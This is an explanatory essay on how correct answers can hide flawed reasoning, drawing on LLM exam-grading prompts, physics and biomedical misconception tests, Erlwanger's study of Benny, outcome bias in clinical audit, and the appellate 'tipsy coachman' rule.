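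How leniently an AI model marks depends partly on its instructions. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models mark about 28 university exam scripts twice, once with a strict prompt that demanded complete justification and once with a liberal one that credited valid ideas even if they were imperfectly expressed. The liberal prompt brought all six closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few scripts, the drop in correlation could be noise, but it could also mean that the liberal prompt made the model worse at telling strong students from weak ones.

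## How often students are right for the wrong reasons, and what answer-only marking teaches them

Exam results can't show how many correct answers come from bad reasoning, because many scripts contain little or no working. Researchers have to ask students about their reasoning separately. Studies of physics students in Japan and biomedical students in the Netherlands found that false positives (correct answers reached by bad reasoning) were common, but much more common on some questions than on others.

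### The car and the truck

The Force Concept Inventory, one of the most widely used tests in physics education, has 30 multiple-choice questions on forces and motion. Each question has five options, and the test's designers based the wrong ones on students' common misconceptions. When they interviewed students, they still found that false positives were "fairly common".

Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, tried to measure how often students choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. They started from interviews in 2010 with 16 students at three Japanese universities, who took the test and then explained each answer. On questions 6, 7 and 16, some students had chosen the right option for clearly wrong reasons.

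In question 16, a car pushes a truck at a constant speed, and students compare the car's force on the truck with the truck's force on the car. The forces are equal because of Newton's third law, which says that when one object pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. Some students said instead that the forces were equal because both vehicles were moving at a constant speed. They misapplied Newton's first law, which says that an object keeps a constant velocity when the forces on it balance. That law concerns the forces on a single object. Friction and air resistance on the truck balance the car's push, while the truck's push acts on the car and so isn't part of that balance.

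Both lines of reasoning give the right answer while the speed is constant. If the car speeds up, a student who relies on the first law will wrongly conclude that the car pushes harder than the truck pushes back. In the interviews, eight in ten correct answers to question 16 came from this confusion.

In question 7, someone swings a steel ball in a horizontal circle on a string, and the string breaks. Students choose the ball's path as seen from above. The ball flies off in a straight line in the direction it was already moving, because no horizontal force acts on it any more. Some students chose that path because they thought a force was still pushing the ball along it. Students can easily make the same mistake on question 6.

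Sixteen students are too few to give a reliable rate, so Yasuda and colleagues turned the interview findings into short subquestions. For question 7, they asked for the direction of the force on the ball just after the string breaks and the direction of its velocity. A student who chose the right path but missed either subquestion counted as a false positive. For comparison, they also wrote subquestions for question 5, on which forces act on a moving ball. They chose it because nobody in the interviews had got it right by clearly wrong reasoning. They gave the extended test to 1,145 students at four Japanese universities at the start of introductory physics courses and got 1,110 usable responses.

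The average score was 53%, or about 16 out of 30. Among students who scored 15, 57% had a false positive on question 6, 62% on question 7 and 55% on question 16, but 11% on question 5. Only a small part of the sample scored exactly 15, so each percentage is rough, but Yasuda and colleagues found a similar gap throughout the middle of the score range.

These are percentages of all students with that score, including those who got the question wrong, so the share of correct answers that were false positives is at least as high. For these students, at least 62% of the correct answers to question 7 came with a wrong answer about the force or the velocity.

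The four percentages add up to 185%, so students who scored 15 points got an average of 1.85 of them from false positives on these four questions alone. The other 26 questions presumably added more. Among students who got all 30 questions right, false positives on the four made up only about 2% of the score, or roughly half a point.

These estimates depend on how well the subquestions detect understanding. A student who understands the physics but slips on a subquestion is counted as a false positive, and one who guesses the subquestions correctly is counted as understanding it. Yasuda and colleagues suspect that the second error is more common, which would make their estimates too low, but they didn't test this. Question 5 had four subquestions instead of two, which gave students more chances to slip, but it produced far fewer false positives. This is some evidence that slips didn't inflate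 the estimates much, though it is weaker if few students at that level got question 5 right, because few answers could then have been false positives.

Teachers mostly use the test to compare a class's scores before and after a course. Yasuda and colleagues found that false positives are most common in the middle of the score range. The comparison therefore overstates what a class has learned if it moves from low scores to middling ones, and understates it if the class moves from middling scores to high ones. The error would cancel out if it were the same both times, and Yasuda and colleagues give this possibility as one reason for leaving the questions as they are.

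### Asking for the reason as well

Another way to check the reasoning is to make it part of the question. In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, Treagust describes the two-tier test, which he helped establish in the 1980s. The first tier asks a factual question with two to four options. The second asks for the reason, usually with four options. A student gets credit only if both choices are right. Test writers take the wrong reasons from interviews, students' written explanations and earlier research, so that the options resemble what students think.

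In one of Treagust's examples, students judge whether it is true that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can be used as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces. It is true, because strong forces hold the charged magnesium and oxide ions together. A student who thinks the compound is held together by strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, will also answer "true". A teacher who saw only the first-tier answer could not tell this student from one who understood the bonding.

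Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019), in *Informing the uninformed*, gave 81 second-year biomedical students in Leiden four yes/no questions about the heart and circulation, each followed by four to six possible explanations. The students averaged 3.07 out of 4 on the yes/no answers alone. The average fell to 1.57 when a point also required the right explanation, so about half of the correct answers came with a wrong explanation.

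For one question, students had to say whether a red blood cell takes less time to pass through the lungs' circulation than through the rest of the body's. It does, because the two circuits are connected in series and so have the same blood flow, but the lungs' circuit holds less blood. About 76% of the students answered "yes", but only 29% also chose the explanation about the volume of blood. Another 11% answered "yes" and explained it by saying that the flow is the same in both circuits, which is true but can't by itself explain why the times differ.

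Guessing explains a good deal of the fall from 3.07 to 1.57, but less than half. A student who knows nothing has a 50% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, but only an 8% to 12.5% chance of getting both tiers right. Versteeg and colleagues also give scores for each question corrected for guessing, which add up to 2.12 for the answers alone and 1.28 for both tiers. This correction shrinks the drop from 1.5 points to about 0.85.

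A lucky guess and a right answer with a wrong explanation are both false positives, but a student with a wrong explanation has to unlearn it as well as learn the material. To separate the two, Versteeg and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. When only the yes/no answers counted, 10% of all responses were wrong but confident, and this rose to 29% when the explanations counted too. The students were poor judges of which responses were sound. After adjusting for differences in how confident students generally were, they rated their fully correct responses only 0.27 points higher than the rest.

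The Leiden results can't give a rate for medical education in general, because they come from only four questions, on topics the researchers chose because students often misunderstand them. The three physics questions have a similar limit, since Yasuda and colleagues picked them because interviews had exposed wrong reasoning there. Both studies show how often students can reach right answers by wrong reasoning when a question suits a common mistake. The 11% on question 5 may be closer to the rate on an ordinary question, though it comes from only one question.

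### Guessing the reason

The second tier is also a multiple-choice question, so students can get it right for the wrong reasons too. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) discusses a study in which Griffard and Wandersee (2001) had six college students think aloud while taking a two-tier test on photosynthesis. The study raised a concern that a student can pick a reason by checking which option follows logically from the answer she has already given. In the magnesium example, one wrong reason is that the forces between the compound's molecules are weak. A student who knows no chemistry can rule that out, since weak forces are an odd reason for something to resist heat.

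Tactics like this make students look better than they are, but two-tier tests can also make them look worse. Griffard and Wandersee couldn't tell whether some mistakes came from misconceptions or from unnecessary wording in the test. Other researchers have pointed out that a partly correct reason can attract students who understand the topic. The Leiden test's option about equal blood flow may be an example, because equal flow is half of the full explanation. Six students are enough to show that these problems can occur, but not how often.

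Some test designers now leave a blank space where students can write their own reason. Others, such as Versteeg and colleagues, add confidence ratings. Even so, Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues reviewed 273 studies and found that interviews were still the most common way to diagnose misconceptions. Researchers used interviews in 53% of the studies and two-tier tests in 9%. Interviews are slow, and a careless interviewer can bias the results, but a good interviewer can keep asking until the student's reasoning is clear.

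### Benny's rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973), one of the most widely read interview studies in mathematics education, describes what Stanley Erlwanger found when he asked a 12-year-old American boy to explain his work. Erlwanger, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who were struggling. The boy, whom he called Benny, didn't seem to be struggling. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils, and he was in a small group that had finished more units than the rest of the class.

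The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme that divided mathematics into a long sequence of small objectives. Pupils worked through printed exercises on their own and took frequent tests. They needed at least 80% to pass a unit. A teacher's aide checked their answers against a key and returned the work immediately. Benny had learned mathematics this way since second grade.

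For sums with decimals, Benny ignored the decimal points and calculated with whole numbers. He then counted the digits after the points in the question and put the same number of digits after the point in his answer.

| Question | Whole-number calculation | Digits after the points | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
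| .2 × .3 × .4 | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | 3 | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| 4 + 1.6 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 748 − 7 = 741 | 2 | 7.41 | .48 |

Schools teach this method for multiplication, where it always works. Tenths multiplied by tenths give hundredths, so one digit after each point in the question means two in the answer. But tenths added to tenths are still tenths. Benny's rule always makes the total too small when the numbers being added are positive and at least one has a digit after the point.

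Benny explained both .35 and .07 by saying that there were two points in the question. He didn't know why the rule worked for multiplication, so he had no reason to expect it to fail for addition. A teacher could have set him a page of multiplications without seeing a mistake, but one addition would have exposed his misunderstanding.

Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then putting in a decimal point, so 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5. When Erlwanger pointed out that 4/11 and 11/4 gave the same result, Benny agreed and saw nothing wrong with it.

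### How the marking kept the rules alive

Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. But the key listed only one answer to each question, so the aide marked him wrong if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2. His complaint was justified. He told Erlwanger that the aide and the teacher "have to go by the key".

From this Benny drew a much broader and mistaken conclusion, that his other answers were also right when the aide marked them wrong, and that the key just had them in a different form. For example, he worked out 2 + .8 as 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10. Although the two questions are the same sum and his answers are different numbers, Benny thought they were the same answer in two forms, and that he would lose the mark if he gave one where the key had the other.

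When Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, which often worked well enough for him to pass. He agreed with Erlwanger that finding answers was like a game, and called it a "wild goose chase". Erlwanger doesn't say how many of Benny's marks came from rules that gave right answers and how many from matching the key, but the aide recorded progress either way.

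The marking therefore gave Benny no reason to doubt his rules. He took his correct answers as proof that the rules worked. His wrong answers should have been evidence against them, but he had seen the aide reject equivalent fractions that were correct, so he assumed that his other rejected answers were correct too.

The teacher couldn't easily correct this, because she saw his work only if he brought it to her. The exercises didn't help either, because many began with a model answer in dotted numerals, which Benny would trace before racing through the rest by following the pattern. Erlwanger blamed the programme's tests in particular, because they rewarded correct answers "regardless of how they were obtained".

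Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks, 45 minutes at a time. After the first conversations, he used the visits to reteach Benny decimals and fractions. Five weeks later he interviewed Benny again. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he still said .3 + .4 was .07, while giving .7 for 3/10 + 4/10. When Erlwanger put the two answers side by side, Benny said they differed because one question had decimals and the other didn't.

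Measuring things seems to have unsettled him more. He found that he was 157.5 cm tall and his friend 145.5 cm, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm. His rule gave 30.30. He couldn't dismiss this as the same answer written in a different form from the key's, and Erlwanger describes him as determined to find an explanation.

### What one boy can show

Benny's teacher had assumed that nobody could get so far through the programme without understanding the earlier work. Benny's case is enough to disprove that if Erlwanger reported the interviews accurately, and the long excerpts he prints make his account convincing. They are also direct evidence of how Benny responded to the marking, because he describes changing his answers to match the key.

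Benny's case can't show how many other pupils were like him. It is also weak evidence that the marking created his rules, because Erlwanger had no comparison group of similar pupils whose teacher read their working. Children can invent bad rules under any system, so Benny might have started adding decimals this way in an ordinary classroom too, though a teacher there would have had more chances to notice.

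Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cited the Benny study. About a quarter of the individual citations used it to support the claim that correct answers don't imply understanding, which it does support. However, Leatham and Winiecke also report that some authors got the details wrong or generalized too far. They defend the study's trustworthiness partly on the grounds that other researchers keep relying on it, but this is a weak argument, because people also repeat a memorable story when it is unusual. The Japanese and Dutch studies are better evidence that the problem is widespread, but they measured students only once and so can't show how marking affects them over time.

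### Whether rewarded mistakes are harder to correct

Misconceptions are stubborn in general, so Benny's years of good marks may not be why he still wrote .07 after all that extra teaching. Oliver and Troemel, in *Self-Explaining Photosynthesis to Achieve Conceptual Change*, call changing misconceptions in the classroom "notoriously difficult". *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context* makes the same point about common beliefs, such as the idea that heavier balls fall faster even without air resistance. People can pick up such beliefs from everyday life, without ever getting marks for them.

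Learning the right idea doesn't necessarily remove the wrong one, either. *Trees Live on Soil and Sunshine!*, a study of 885 people ranging from sixth graders to university students, found that scientific and mistaken ideas about how trees nourish themselves coexist. At every level of education, people gave more scientific ideas in response to one of the study's two questions than to the other. Similarly, after his extra lessons, Benny could add three tenths and four tenths correctly as fractions but not as decimals. A test with only the fraction question would have suggested that the lessons had worked.

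Full marks probably reinforce a wrong method, since a pupil who gets them has no reason to look for a mistake and each success gives her more practice in the method. To measure this, researchers would need to compare pupils who have the same wrong rule but different histories of marks, and then teach them all the right method. Erlwanger couldn't do that because he studied only one boy, in a class where the aide marked everyone by the same key.

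## How clinical audit separates good care from good luck

Patients sometimes recover after careless treatment or die after good care. A teacher who suspects that a right answer was lucky can set another question, but reviewers of a doctor's work can't rerun a patient's case. They therefore need a way to judge the care that doesn't depend on how one patient fared.

Many clinical audits use a scheme set out in 1966 by Avedis Donabedian, a physician at the University of Michigan, which divides the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a clinic has to work with, such as its staff and equipment. Process is what the clinicians do, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. For a patient who arrives short of breath, structure includes whether the clinic can arrange a chest scan, process includes whether the doctor considers a blood clot in the lung as well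 as pneumonia, and outcome is whether the patient recovers.

Medical records mostly show what doctors did and not why, so judging process isn't quite the same as judging reasoning. A doctor who orders the right scan out of habit looks the same on paper as one who thought carefully about clots. An audit can establish that the doctor took the right step, but finding out whether she had a good reason requires studying the case closely or asking her.

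### The steps of an audit

NHS England's current guide, *Clinical audits and registries* (2026), describes clinical audit as a way to determine whether care meets agreed standards. Auditors start with a measurable criterion. Patient.info's *audit and audit cycle* gives the example that all patients with coronary heart disease should have their lipids (fats in the blood, such as cholesterol) checked every year. Auditors then set a standard, the level of care they expect.

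Suppose a practice has 200 such patients and sets a standard that 90% of them should have the check. The auditors find that 140 of them, or 70%, had it. The practice starts sending automatic reminders, and the auditors count again a year later to see whether the reminders worked.

These steps match the four stages that the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) sets out in *Criteria and indicators of best practice in clinical audit* (2012): planning, measuring performance, implementing change and sustaining the improvement. NHS England commissions many national audits through HQIP. HQIP wants auditors to base their standards on the best available evidence, agree them with the clinicians concerned, and use a representative sample of patients.

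Auditors count a missed lipid check against the practice even if the patient's heart is fine, and they credit the practice for a completed check even if the patient then has a heart attack. They choose the criterion before they open the records, so they can't adjust it once they know who fell ill.

Auditors can't write a criterion for every situation. When a case is unusual or has gone badly wrong, hospitals ask experienced clinicians to read the record and assess the care using their own judgment. These clinicians usually know how the case ended.

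### How the ending changes the rating

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The man survives in one version and dies in another. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

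The physician made the same decision both times, and it was a good one in terms of expected years of life. If the five extra years apply to patients who survive the operation, the man could expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without it. The students knew about the 8% risk, so his death gave them no new information about the decision. They still rated the physician 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

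Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they had ignored it, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each rated both versions. Many remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The physician's average rating was 1.81 when the patient survived and 0.45 when the patient died.

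Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Some of what psychologists call outcome bias may therefore be a sincere opinion about what makes a decision good. It can't all be, because the participants who said outcomes shouldn't count also gave better ratings when the patient survived.

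In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people preferred a lucky decision-maker to one who had decided better. They imagined a student drawing a card from one of two decks. If it was red, they and the student would each win $20. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. The student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, but not after a red one. When the student won both times, 13 of 29 people became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost both times, she had made the better choice by switching, but three people became more willing and 12 became less willing.

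### Doctors judging doctors

Outcomes also affect how doctors judge other doctors' work. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care.

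Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The injury's severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Caplan and colleagues' reviewers gave the same care very different ratings, even if every reviewer reasoned sensibly. An anaesthesiologist could argue that a permanent injury may point to a mistake the case summary left out, since no summary contains everything. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference when a reviewer knows less than the doctor did. But Caplan and colleagues had invented one of the two endings in each pair, so that ending couldn't be evidence about the care.

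These comparisons can't show whether bad endings lower ratings or good ones raise them, because every reviewer knew the ending. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) added a version with no ending. The study gave four cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. The table shows how many rated the care adequate in each of three cases.

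| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the care was good, a bad outcome roughly halved the share of doctors who approved of it, while a good outcome made almost no difference. When the care was poor, a good outcome raised the share from 8% to 24%. A bad outcome couldn't lower it much, since hardly any doctors approved of the care to begin with. Only about a third of the doctors saw each version, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In the fourth case, where the care was excellent, the outcome made no clear difference.

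Some of this effect comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Doctors who read the chest pain case without an ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 49%. Those who knew the patient had done badly put it at 62%, and those who knew he had done well put it at 38%. A reviewer who thinks harm was likely will expect the doctor to have guarded against it. Baron and Hershey's students knew the exact risk, so hindsight bias is a poor explanation of their ratings.

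### A lucky diagnosis passes

Outcome bias can decide whether a trainee passes. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors in Rotterdam to mark trainee doctors in six invented cases. In one case, a trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering or testing for a clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case, and in the other she gets worse because she did have a clot.

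Across the six cases, the supervisors gave an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 when the trainee's guess was right and 5.25 when it was wrong. The lowest passing mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average was a pass only when the guess was right. The trainee who guessed right is a false positive, because he named the correct diagnosis without ruling out a dangerous alternative. Medical AI models can also give a faulty rationale for a correct diagnosis.

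Supervisors scored the same reasoning a point lower when the patient did badly. Yet about 97% of the remarks in their written feedback concerned the diagnostic process, so a trainee who read it would reasonably think that his supervisor had marked his reasoning. The 97% includes every remark that didn't focus on the result, because the researchers counted all of these as remarks about process.

Reviewers also find more faults when they know a case ended badly. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) had 37 physicians read eight cases and pick out the doctor's cognitive biases from a list. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of thinking, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one.

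They also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement scores were between 0.000 and 0.044, little or no better than chance. So if a hospital asked two physicians to explain the same missed diagnosis this way, they would probably list different biases.

It isn't clear that experience solves the problem of outcome bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, asked 181 American doctors and medical students to rate simple bets, such as giving up a certain $10 for a coin toss that pays $15 or nothing. Senior doctors showed about a third as much outcome bias as students. But once Liaw and colleagues took seniority into account, older participants showed more bias than younger ones. Plaum and colleagues found that years of practice made no difference.

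Training in patient safety may help a little. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents and varied how much harm the patient suffered. The safety experts blamed staff less than the public did. But six of the 41 experts recommended a punitive measure when the patient suffered little or no harm, and ten did when the patient died. These numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that experts are immune to the influence of outcomes.

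### Careless care that nobody reviews

A hospital can't correct careless treatment that it never reviews. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well, and hospitals also tend to investigate only care that turns out badly. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that several Dutch university hospitals concentrate on the records of patients who died because they expect to find more preventable harm there.

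Suppose doctors at a hospital see 1,000 breathless patients and fail to consider a clot in 200 of them. Serious harm follows in 5% of those 200 cases and in 1% of the other 800, so 10 patients are harmed after careless decisions and 8 after careful ones. If the hospital reviews only those 18 patients, it will miss 190 of the 200 careless decisions.

The hospital will also get a false picture of its doctors, because 10 of the 18 reviewed cases (56%) involve carelessness, although the true rate is 20%. It can't tell from those 18 cases how common the mistake is or how much it raises the risk, because it doesn't know how often doctors made the same mistake without a bad outcome. If it reviewed 100 of the uneventful cases at random, it would expect to find about 19 careless ones.

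It makes sense to start with harm because reviewers' time is scarce and, in this example, a case that ended badly is about three times as likely to contain a mistake as one that didn't. The family of a patient who died also deserves an explanation. But people want to investigate serious harm even when there is no more to learn from it. In the study by Lea and colleagues, the staff did the same things in every version, but participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 out of 5 when there was little or no harm and at 4.73 when the patient died.

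Doctors whose mistakes do no harm may also learn the wrong lesson from them. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* warns that a good result can reinforce a surgeon's decision even if no evidence supported it. Benny, the boy who added decimals by a bad rule, likewise took his correct answers as proof that the rule was right. The review advises surgical teams to discuss their successes too, and to ask, "Did we get this right for the right reasons?"

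Criterion-based audits avoid the problem if they cover all patients or a representative sample. For example, NHS England describes CVDPREVENT as a national audit of heart disease prevention that automatically extracts data from GPs' records. A computer can count missed checks among patients who are well, which would be tedious for a person. Counting can't yet replace a clinician's judgement on an unusual case, so hospitals that want to learn from lucky escapes still need people to read some records of patients who came to no harm.

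### Hiding the ending

The obvious way to prevent outcome bias is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. A hospital could provide only the record up to the moment of the decision. Medical researchers already worry about outcome bias when they test prediction methods on old records. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* concerns a score that doctors use to estimate the risk to patients with chest pain. Someone scoring an old case who knows that the patient went on to have a heart attack may describe his symptoms as more suspicious than she otherwise would, which makes the score seem to predict better than it does.

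Plaum and colleagues' version without an ending shows the ratings reviewers give when they don't know the outcome, but the study didn't involve a real investigation. Lea and colleagues list withholding the outcome, known as blinding, among the methods that still need testing in incident investigations.

Blinding a reviewer to the outcome fails if the hospital sends her only disasters, because she can guess that each case ended badly. She needs to see uneventful cases too. Even then, she may have heard about the patient from colleagues. Investigators also need to learn the outcome eventually, because it may reveal a fault that nobody suspected. A committee could therefore rate the decision first and then read the rest of the record.

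Hiding the ending removes one source of unfairness, but reviewers can still disagree. Of the doctors who read Plaum and colleagues' injury case without an ending, 31% thought the care was adequate and 69% did not, so a verdict from any one of them would still depend partly on luck.

### Explicit criteria and structured reviews

The anaesthesiologists in the 1991 study relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, and Caplan and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of this kind of expert review. Hospitals can give reviewers less freedom by using a form with specific questions. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers used such a form on 430 deaths of surgical patients. Their agreement was 0.85 on whether there had been a decision-making error, and 0.69 across all four types of error on the form. Both figures are far higher than the near-zero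 agreement on cognitive biases, although the reviewers were answering different questions about different cases.

*Proposal of a Standardized Questionnaire to Structure Clinical Peer Reviews* reports agreement of 0.77 on whether there was room for improvement in the care of patients who died after pancreatic surgery. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.47. In the Dutch work on record review, reviewers agreed reasonably well on whether care had harmed a patient, but not on whether anyone could have prevented the harm, which is the question that matters for judging the doctor.

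British hospitals often use structured judgement review, in which clinicians record and score their judgements of a patient's care in a standard format. *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19* describes a version from Salford, England. A team first extracted more than 60 items of information about each patient who had died. Four senior clinicians then separately scored how avoidable the death was, and met to agree on a final score. Scoring separately first makes it harder for one confident colleague to sway the others.

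Other projects add training and supervision. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors took a day's training and reviewed deaths at hospitals where they had never worked. If a death seemed at all avoidable, they discussed it with an expert reviewer. This helped protect doctors from unfair criticism, but a reviewer who wrongly thought a death was unavoidable didn't have to discuss it with anyone.

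Reviewers can agree closely and still share the same outcome bias. In all of these projects with structured forms, the reviewers knew the patients had died, which could have made them equally harsh. A better test would be to repeat Caplan and colleagues' experiment with a structured form and see whether the ratings still change with the patient's outcome. Lea and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how bias affects structured judgement review.

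### The case for judging by results

Patients go to a doctor to get better, and a perfect process that doesn't help them is of little use. Process measures often predict patients' results only weakly. An audit criterion usually covers one step out of many, and if nearly every hospital already meets it, it can't explain why their results differ.

Process measures also encourage box-ticking. A practice that checks every heart patient's lipids fully meets a criterion for testing, even if it ignores the high readings. Auditors can add a criterion for treating high readings, but they can't write one for everything a good doctor notices. Patient outcomes reflect all of the doctor's work, including the parts no criterion covers.

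Luck matters much less when there are many patients. Suppose that 8% of a competent surgeon's patients die and 16% of a bad surgeon's, and that one surgeon in ten is bad. A single death raises the probability that a surgeon is bad from 10% to 18%. If 32 of 200 patients die, the probability rises to 99%. Learning from a long record is not outcome bias, which is a mistake about single decisions whose risks the reviewer already knows.

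The comparison is fair only if the surgeons have similar patients, or if the auditors adjust for the differences. Suppose one surgeon operates on 100 patients with a 2% risk of death and 100 with a 14% risk, while another operates on 200 patients with a 2% risk. An average surgeon would lose 16 of the first surgeon's patients and 4 of the second's. If the first surgeon loses 16 patients and the second loses 8, the second has the worse record, although half as many of his patients died.

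Even this result could be bad luck. If 100 average surgeons each had the second group of patients, about five would lose 8 or more by chance. Auditors also can't adjust for risks that nobody recorded. NHS England therefore wants expert clinicians and statisticians to develop and update the risk models for individual consultants, especially where the results could affect someone's right to practise. It warns that clinicians may otherwise avoid complex cases. That would improve their figures but leave the patients who most need them worse off.

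NHS England tells auditors to measure both processes and outcomes. It says comparing outcomes works best when one organisation is responsible for a specific procedure that leads to a specific result, as with a hip replacement. For the yearly lipid check, the outcome that matters may be a heart attack ten years later, after the patient has changed doctors and started smoking, so it makes more sense to count the checks.

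## When courts uphold a correct decision that was wrongly reasoned

An appeal court can often work through a legal question again from the written record. If a trial judge reached the right result by a bad argument, the appeal court can supply a good one. American appeal courts routinely do this for trial judges, but they generally uphold a government agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time.

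### The tipsy coachman

Daly (2025), in *Appellate Practice*, traces the rule for trial judges to Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1827 that a higher court would certainly affirm a correct judgment even if the judge's reasoning was unsound. The nickname "tipsy coachman" rule comes from a Georgia case, Lee v. Porter (1879). The judge observed that people often find the truth when "wholly unable to find the way that leads to it". He quoted Oliver Goldsmith's poem about a man who acted rightly and argued wrongly, "The coachman was tipsy, the chariot drove home." According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Tipsy Coachman Rule" (in Florida)*, the name caught on more in Florida than in Georgia.

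In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government defended one tax bill on three successive theories. A company had given a shareholder, Gowran, about 534 new shares as a dividend, then bought them from him three months later for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner said that Gowran owed tax because the company had redeemed the shares. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that theory but upheld the bill on the theory that the dividend itself was taxable. The Supreme Court rejected this second theory too, because a statute exempted dividends paid in shares.

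The government won anyway, on a third theory that it first raised on appeal. It argued that the shares had cost Gowran nothing, so everything he got for selling them was taxable income. The Court agreed, and held that if Gowran owed the tax, it didn't matter that the commissioner and the Board had both given wrong reasons. But because the theory was new, the Court let Gowran ask for a chance to prove new facts in reply.

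The usual justification for upholding such a decision is that it would be wasteful to send the case back so that the trial judge can reach the same result again. Shatz (2018), in *A Class-ic Exception*, contrasts the courts' approach with school maths, where a right answer without working earns few points. The exam board AQA is more generous to bare answers, but it takes marks off a pupil whose working is clearly invalid. An appeal court, by contrast, will affirm a correct decision even if the judge has written out the bad reason in full.

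This leniency makes sense because an appeal court is deciding which side should win, not grading the judge. It would be unfair to take a victory away from someone who deserved it because the judge argued badly. The court also has no answer key, so it can tell that the result is right only by finding a sound argument for it. The final judgment therefore rests on sound reasoning, though not the trial judge's. The court can also point out the judge's mistake while upholding the result, whereas the aide who marked Benny's decimals never pointed out the mistakes in his reasoning.

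### What the appeal court can't supply

An appeal court can supply a legal argument, but it usually can't supply missing facts. In *Hall v. Virginia Employment Commission*, Judge Petty (2013) considered a case in which a court had tried to do so. Jill Hall's employers called her to a meeting about her lateness and absences. She insisted on recording it on her phone, and they told her to collect her things and leave. The Employment Commission refused her unemployment benefits because it considered trying to record the meeting misconduct. It added that the employer didn't need to prove any earlier misconduct.

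A local court upheld the refusal without deciding whether the recording was misconduct, reasoning that one of the employer's other complaints would have been enough. Petty and his colleagues reversed because this "right reason" depended on whether Hall's excuses for her absences were believable, which the Commission had never decided. They sent the case back for the local court to rule on the recording, the ground the Commission had relied on.

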